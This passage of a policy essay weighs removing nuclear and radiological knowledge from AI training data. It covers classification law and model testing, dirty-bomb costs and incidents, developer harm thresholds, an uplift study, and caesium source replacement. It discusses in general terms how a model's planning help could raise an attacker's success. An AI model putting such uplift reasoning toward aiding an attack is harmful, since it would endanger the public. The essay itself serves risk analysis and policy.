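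It is also unclear how to treat a model's wrong answers. The DOE's rules define information as "facts, data, or knowledge", so an invented, useless design arguably doesn't qualify. But an official who declared an answer harmless because it was wrong would be commenting on its accuracy. After a few such declarations, people could guess which of the model's other answers were right.

If Zhang and Henderson are correct, the law could discourage the tests that would show whether removal is needed. A company that got a model to produce a real nuclear secret would have a classified transcript on its own computers and good reason to believe the model was dangerous. It could avoid both by not testing. Filtering might give a developer some legal protection, because the developer could point to the deleted documents as evidence that it had tried to keep secrets out. Prosecutors could reply that the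 developer filtered them because it knew the danger.

The DOE's rules also require anyone who plans to publicly release material that may contain Restricted Data to have officials review it first. If that applied to weights, a developer would need the department's approval before releasing an open-weight model that might contain such data. Officials would have to question the model, because they couldn't read its weights as they would a manuscript, and they could never be sure they had asked about everything.

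Zhang and Henderson want the federal government to tell developers, especially smaller companies without contacts in Washington, when a model might contain nuclear secrets and how to get it tested. They doubt that states could act instead, because the federal law may override state rules on nuclear information, including parts of SB 1047, a failed California bill on AI safety. It could also override a state law requiring developers to remove nuclear knowledge.

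Zhang and Henderson also question whether controlling information is still the right approach. They cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student who designed a bomb on paper from public sources in 1976, and report that the government then classified his work. They expected the legal risk to grow as models approached an undergraduate's ability in physics, which the strongest models now far exceed. They suggest that if ordinary people can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on the later steps toward a weapon. Phillips had drawn a similar conclusion and hoped his design would persuade the government to guard plutonium more carefully.

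## Why radiological devices need a separate answer

Secrecy is much less of a problem with dirty bombs. They have no classified design at their centre, so radiation specialists could label dangerous text for a developer without confirming a nuclear secret. Sceptics of removal also lose their two main arguments, that a model lacks the decisive knowledge and that the material is almost impossible to get. But the case for removal is considerably weaker too, because a dirty bomb would do far less harm than a nuclear explosion and an attacker would depend less on what a model could teach.

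### Material in everyday use

Hospitals treat cancer with radioactive sources, and companies use them to sterilise medical equipment, inspect welds and look for oil. The US national registry lists more than 77,000 high-risk sources, according to the NRC's *Response to 2019 GAO Materials Security Audit*. The National Academies' *Radioactive Sources* (2021) reported that the number of such sources had grown by about 30% in 12 years.

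Radioactive sources are easier to obtain than fissile material, but barriers remain. US rules require owners of high-risk sources to vet staff, detect theft and coordinate with the police, and the registry tracks each source from manufacture or import to disposal. Of the 147 incidents that governments reported worldwide for 2024, the IAEA (2025) thought three were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. It found no such connection in 123 and could not tell in the other 21. Nuclear News points out that thieves may only want to resell a device or its metal. Recorded incidents involving non-nuclear radioactive material have increased over the long term, but Physics Today reports that this seems to reflect better detection and reporting.

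Nobody had used a dirty bomb by 2021, according to the National Academies. That is a little surprising if the material and the knowledge are both within reach. Good security may explain it, or groups that want to kill people may prefer simpler weapons. A shortage of technical documents is unlikely to be the main reason, and a filter would not affect the others.

### The likely harm

An accident in Brazil shows what contamination can do to a city. In September 1987, people in Goiânia opened a discarded medical radiation source without knowing what it was. Twenty people went to hospital and four died, according to the IAEA's *Radiation sources*. The authorities screened about 112,000 people and found 249 contaminated. They also evacuated 200 people from 41 houses and demolished seven houses. More than 700 workers took part in the response, which left 3,500 cubic metres of radioactive waste,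 enough to fill 275 lorries.

Part of the burden came from the clean-up limits that officials set afterwards. Under strong political and public pressure, they made the limits much stricter than a cost-benefit analysis would have supported, and the IAEA attributes the large volume of waste directly to those limits. The cost of contamination therefore depends on how people react as well as on how much radiation there is.

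Goiânia was an accident, so it is an imperfect guide to an attack. But according to official assessments, a dirty bomb would probably also cause few radiation deaths and a great deal of disruption. The National Academies consider immediate deaths from radiation unlikely, but think that clean-up, rebuilding and lost access to property could cost billions of dollars.

In 2019 the GAO made a much grimmer assumption, that a large dirty bomb could cause up to $30 billion in damage and clean-up costs and about 1,500 deaths from the evacuation rather than the radiation. NRC staff objected that the GAO had relied on faulty assumptions and ignored federal work to prevent an attack and limit its effects. In the GAO's podcast *Preventing A Dirty Bomb* (2024), Allison Bawden, a GAO director, again spoke of costs in the tens of billions of dollars.

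An accidental leak of radioactive material at a Seattle medical centre in 2019 gives some support to the high cost estimates, though not to the estimate of deaths. The leak caused $156 million in damage and affected more than 80 research programmes, according to FEDagent's *GAO Wants Congress to Force NRC to Act on “Dirty Bomb” Recommendations*. If a leak at one medical centre can cost that much, an attack on a business district could plausibly cost several billion dollars.

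### Which harms count

Whether a dirty bomb belongs among the worst risks from AI depends on how a developer defines them. OpenAI's framework for meeting Californian and European rules defines harm as severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. Goiânia caused far fewer than 50 deaths, and losses from the Seattle leak were about a sixth of the $1 billion threshold. A dirty bomb of the kind the National Academies describe could exceed the financial threshold without causing anywhere near 50 deaths.

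On the GAO's assumptions, a large attack would exceed both thresholds thirtyfold if evacuation deaths count. The financial threshold is also uncertain, because OpenAI does not specify whether "losses" include lost trade or the cost of keeping people out of a contaminated district. Those could make up much of the total for a dirty bomb.

OpenAI lists radiological attacks among the risks the framework covers, but the framework's two upper capability tiers leave them out. A model could therefore help with an attack that OpenAI would call severe and still not reach either tier.

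Anthropic sets a far higher threshold in its voluntary scaling policy, which reserves "catastrophic" for existential or globally destabilising harm. For novel chemical and biological weapons, it has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19. No plausible dirty bomb would do nearly that much harm, so Anthropic can leave dirty bombs out of this policy and still have to address them in the separate framework it wrote to meet legal requirements.

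American agencies have had much the same disagreement for years. According to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024), the NRC bases its security rules on deaths and certain health effects, while the NNSA and an office of the Department of Homeland Security give great weight to economic damage. Those two therefore run programmes to protect materials that the NRC's rules leave vulnerable. GAO wants Congress to make the NRC consider social and economic effects. A bill that would do so went to a House committee in February 2025 and had made no progress a year later.

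The National Academies sided with the GAO in 2021. Their committee concluded that even small releases of radiation can have serious, lasting economic effects, and that safety rules based only on direct radiation injuries may not protect society well enough. It recommended that the NRC and the IAEA consider changing how they rank sources. IAEA representatives told the committee that the agency had no plans to do so.

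A developer that counts only deaths has little reason to filter out radiological knowledge. If it also counts a loss of $1 billion, dirty bombs belong on its list, and might even come before nuclear weapons because they are more likely. That ranking would be a little perverse, because a pass-or-fail test gives the same result for a contaminated district and a destroyed city. Multiplying each event's likelihood by its damage might well put nuclear weapons first. Passing a severity test shows that an attack is worth preventing, but not that a filter would help prevent it.

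### How much an attacker would lose

The easier a task is without help, the less difference an adviser can make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group already holding radioactive material has a 60% chance of carrying out an attack on its own. Even a perfect adviser could make it at most 1.7 times as likely to succeed, because no chance can exceed 100%. With the same help, a group with a 10% chance of making a nuclear device could become ten times as likely to succeed.

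A filter also has less added risk to reverse. If a model raised the first group's chance from 60% to 70% and a filter reversed a third of that increase, the chance would fall to about 67%, a relative cut of roughly 5%. In the earlier nuclear example, the same kind of filter cut the chance by one-sixth.

The best experimental evidence, a study by Gupta and colleagues, gives the sceptics less support. It found that a model materially improved novices' attack plans only in the radiological domain. Supporters of removal can fairly reply that when the barrier is already low, a model's help may be enough for a novice to succeed. However, a better plan does not always lead to a successful attack. More importantly for removal, a model can improve a plan without supplying any radiological facts.

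Planning anything complicated involves breaking a goal into steps, putting them in order, anticipating what might go wrong and preparing an alternative. A model learns to do this from text about building projects, military history, software and weddings, so it would still be able to plan if a developer deleted every document about dirty bombs. Filtering works best on precise, rarely mentioned facts, and planning is a general skill that appears in many kinds of text. Developers would also not want to remove it, because customers pay for models that can carry out long tasks.

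It is not clear which kind of help mattered in the experiment. If general planning help explained the whole improvement, we might expect similar gains in the other three domains. Perhaps planning help shows up most clearly where fewer technical obstacles remain. Or perhaps the model gave people radiological facts they had failed to find by searching, in which case a filter could have reduced the uplift. Researchers could find out by repeating the study with a model trained without radiological text.

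Output safeguards are better suited than filtering to stopping a model from helping plan an attack, because often only the user's purpose distinguishes this from planning a delivery. They offer little protection with an open-weight model, but filtering would still leave the model able to plan.

### What everyone else would lose

An older version of the NRC's fact sheet on dirty bombs says that prompt, accurate information could prevent the panic terrorists want. Fear and confusion are a large part of the damage from a dirty bomb, so public knowledge about radiation can limit it. Information also helps after a nuclear explosion, but it cannot reduce the blast.

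A filter that weakened this defence could do more harm than good. Suppose it made an attack 5% less likely but made any attack 6% more damaging because people had worse information. The expected damage would be 0.95 × 1.06, or about 1.01 times what it was without the filter. Nobody has measured either effect, and both could be smaller. The example excludes the harm the filter would do to everyday work in medicine and industry, even if no attack ever came.

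The National Academies found in 2024 that most of the local, state and regional authorities responsible for nuclear preparedness in the United States lacked adequate training or equipment for a nuclear or radiological event. The Academies recommended giving these authorities and the public simple information in real time, and warned that false information could spread during a crisis. Many people would probably ask a chatbot whether to stay indoors or leave, and a model that had learned little about radiation might give a confident wrong answer. If the GAO is right that evacuation could kill far more people than radiation, a chatbot that needlessly told people to leave could cause deaths.

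Doctors need the knowledge as well. In Goiânia, a week passed after the source was opened before a physician recognised the signs of radiation sickness. Once officials understood how serious the accident was, they closed off the worst areas within a day. A doctor who had never seen such a case might now describe the symptoms to a chatbot, and a model without this knowledge could suggest a more common illness. Recognising radiation sickness would also matter if someone deliberately exposed people to a hidden source, which the National Academies warn could go undetected for some time.

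A developer could try to spare medicine and radiation protection by deleting only documents about attacks, but emergency planners have to write about attacks to prepare for them. A simple keyword filter would probably flag the NRC's advice to the public and both National Academies reports. A better classifier could keep most of this material, but it would also keep many of the facts an attacker might use, because responders need those facts too.

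The NRC faces a similar trade-off when it regulates radioactive sources. Before adding a security requirement, it considers whether the rule might interfere with medical treatment or with inspections of bridges and roads. It adopts measures necessary for security regardless of cost, but weighs the cost of any others. On present evidence, a radiological filter would not count as necessary, and no one has yet shown a clear enough benefit to justify it.

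### Replacing the sources

Governments can also reduce the risk by getting rid of the material. The NNSA encourages American hospitals and laboratories to replace caesium irradiators, which use radioactive caesium to treat blood or conduct research, with X-ray machines. It removes the old machines for free, a service it valued at $500,000 per device in slides from July 2025. The government also pays up to half the price of the replacement, according to a Department of Energy fact sheet.

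The programme has made progress. The NNSA's *Making America safer* (2026) reports that the agency removed 68 radioactive devices in 2025, bringing the total to 800. It had removed or arranged to remove 94% of American caesium blood irradiators, up from 91% the previous July, and expected to meet a congressional goal of eliminating them by the end of 2027. The share is lower when research machines are included, with about three-quarters of all caesium irradiators removed or under contract in mid-2025. North Dakota became the 14th state or territory free of high-risk caesium in July, according to the NNSA (2026). The agency also works abroad, and announced in May that it had removed the last caesium blood irradiator from Lebanon (NNSA, 2026).

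These removals look inexpensive compared with the damage they might prevent. At $500,000 each, 68 removals would cost $34 million, not counting the subsidies for new machines. If a dirty bomb would cause $10 billion in losses, that spending would pay for itself by preventing an attack that had a 1 in 300 chance of happening. A filter might well cost less to build, but removing a source keeps it from every attacker, whichever model they use.

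Replacing radioactive sources can also leave hospitals better off. The National Academies consider X-ray machines as good as caesium for treating blood. They consider linear accelerators, which produce radiation electrically, better than radioactive sources for one common kind of cancer treatment. A filter has no comparable benefit for the people it burdens.

This approach has limits. Eight hundred devices is a small number compared with more than 77,000 high-risk sources, although some devices hold several sources. For most other uses, no replacement is widely accepted. In some poorer countries, switching to new cancer machines has harmed patients because hospitals lacked trained staff or suitable infrastructure. Where that is likely, the National Academies recommend guarding the existing sources better and helping hospitals prepare to switch later. Old sources are also expensive to dispose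 of, and many countries have nowhere to put them.

The US government is pursuing source security and AI testing together. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $2.39 billion for programmes that include nonproliferation, counterterrorism and emergency response. Radiological security is only one part of this, but the stated priorities include eliminating unwanted radioactive sources and replacing others. The department also wants to keep experts who can promptly evaluate frontier AI models' knowledge of radiological and nuclear subjects. Their tests would be most useful to a developer considering a filter if they separated radiological facts from general help with planning, since a filter could remove the facts but not the planning help.
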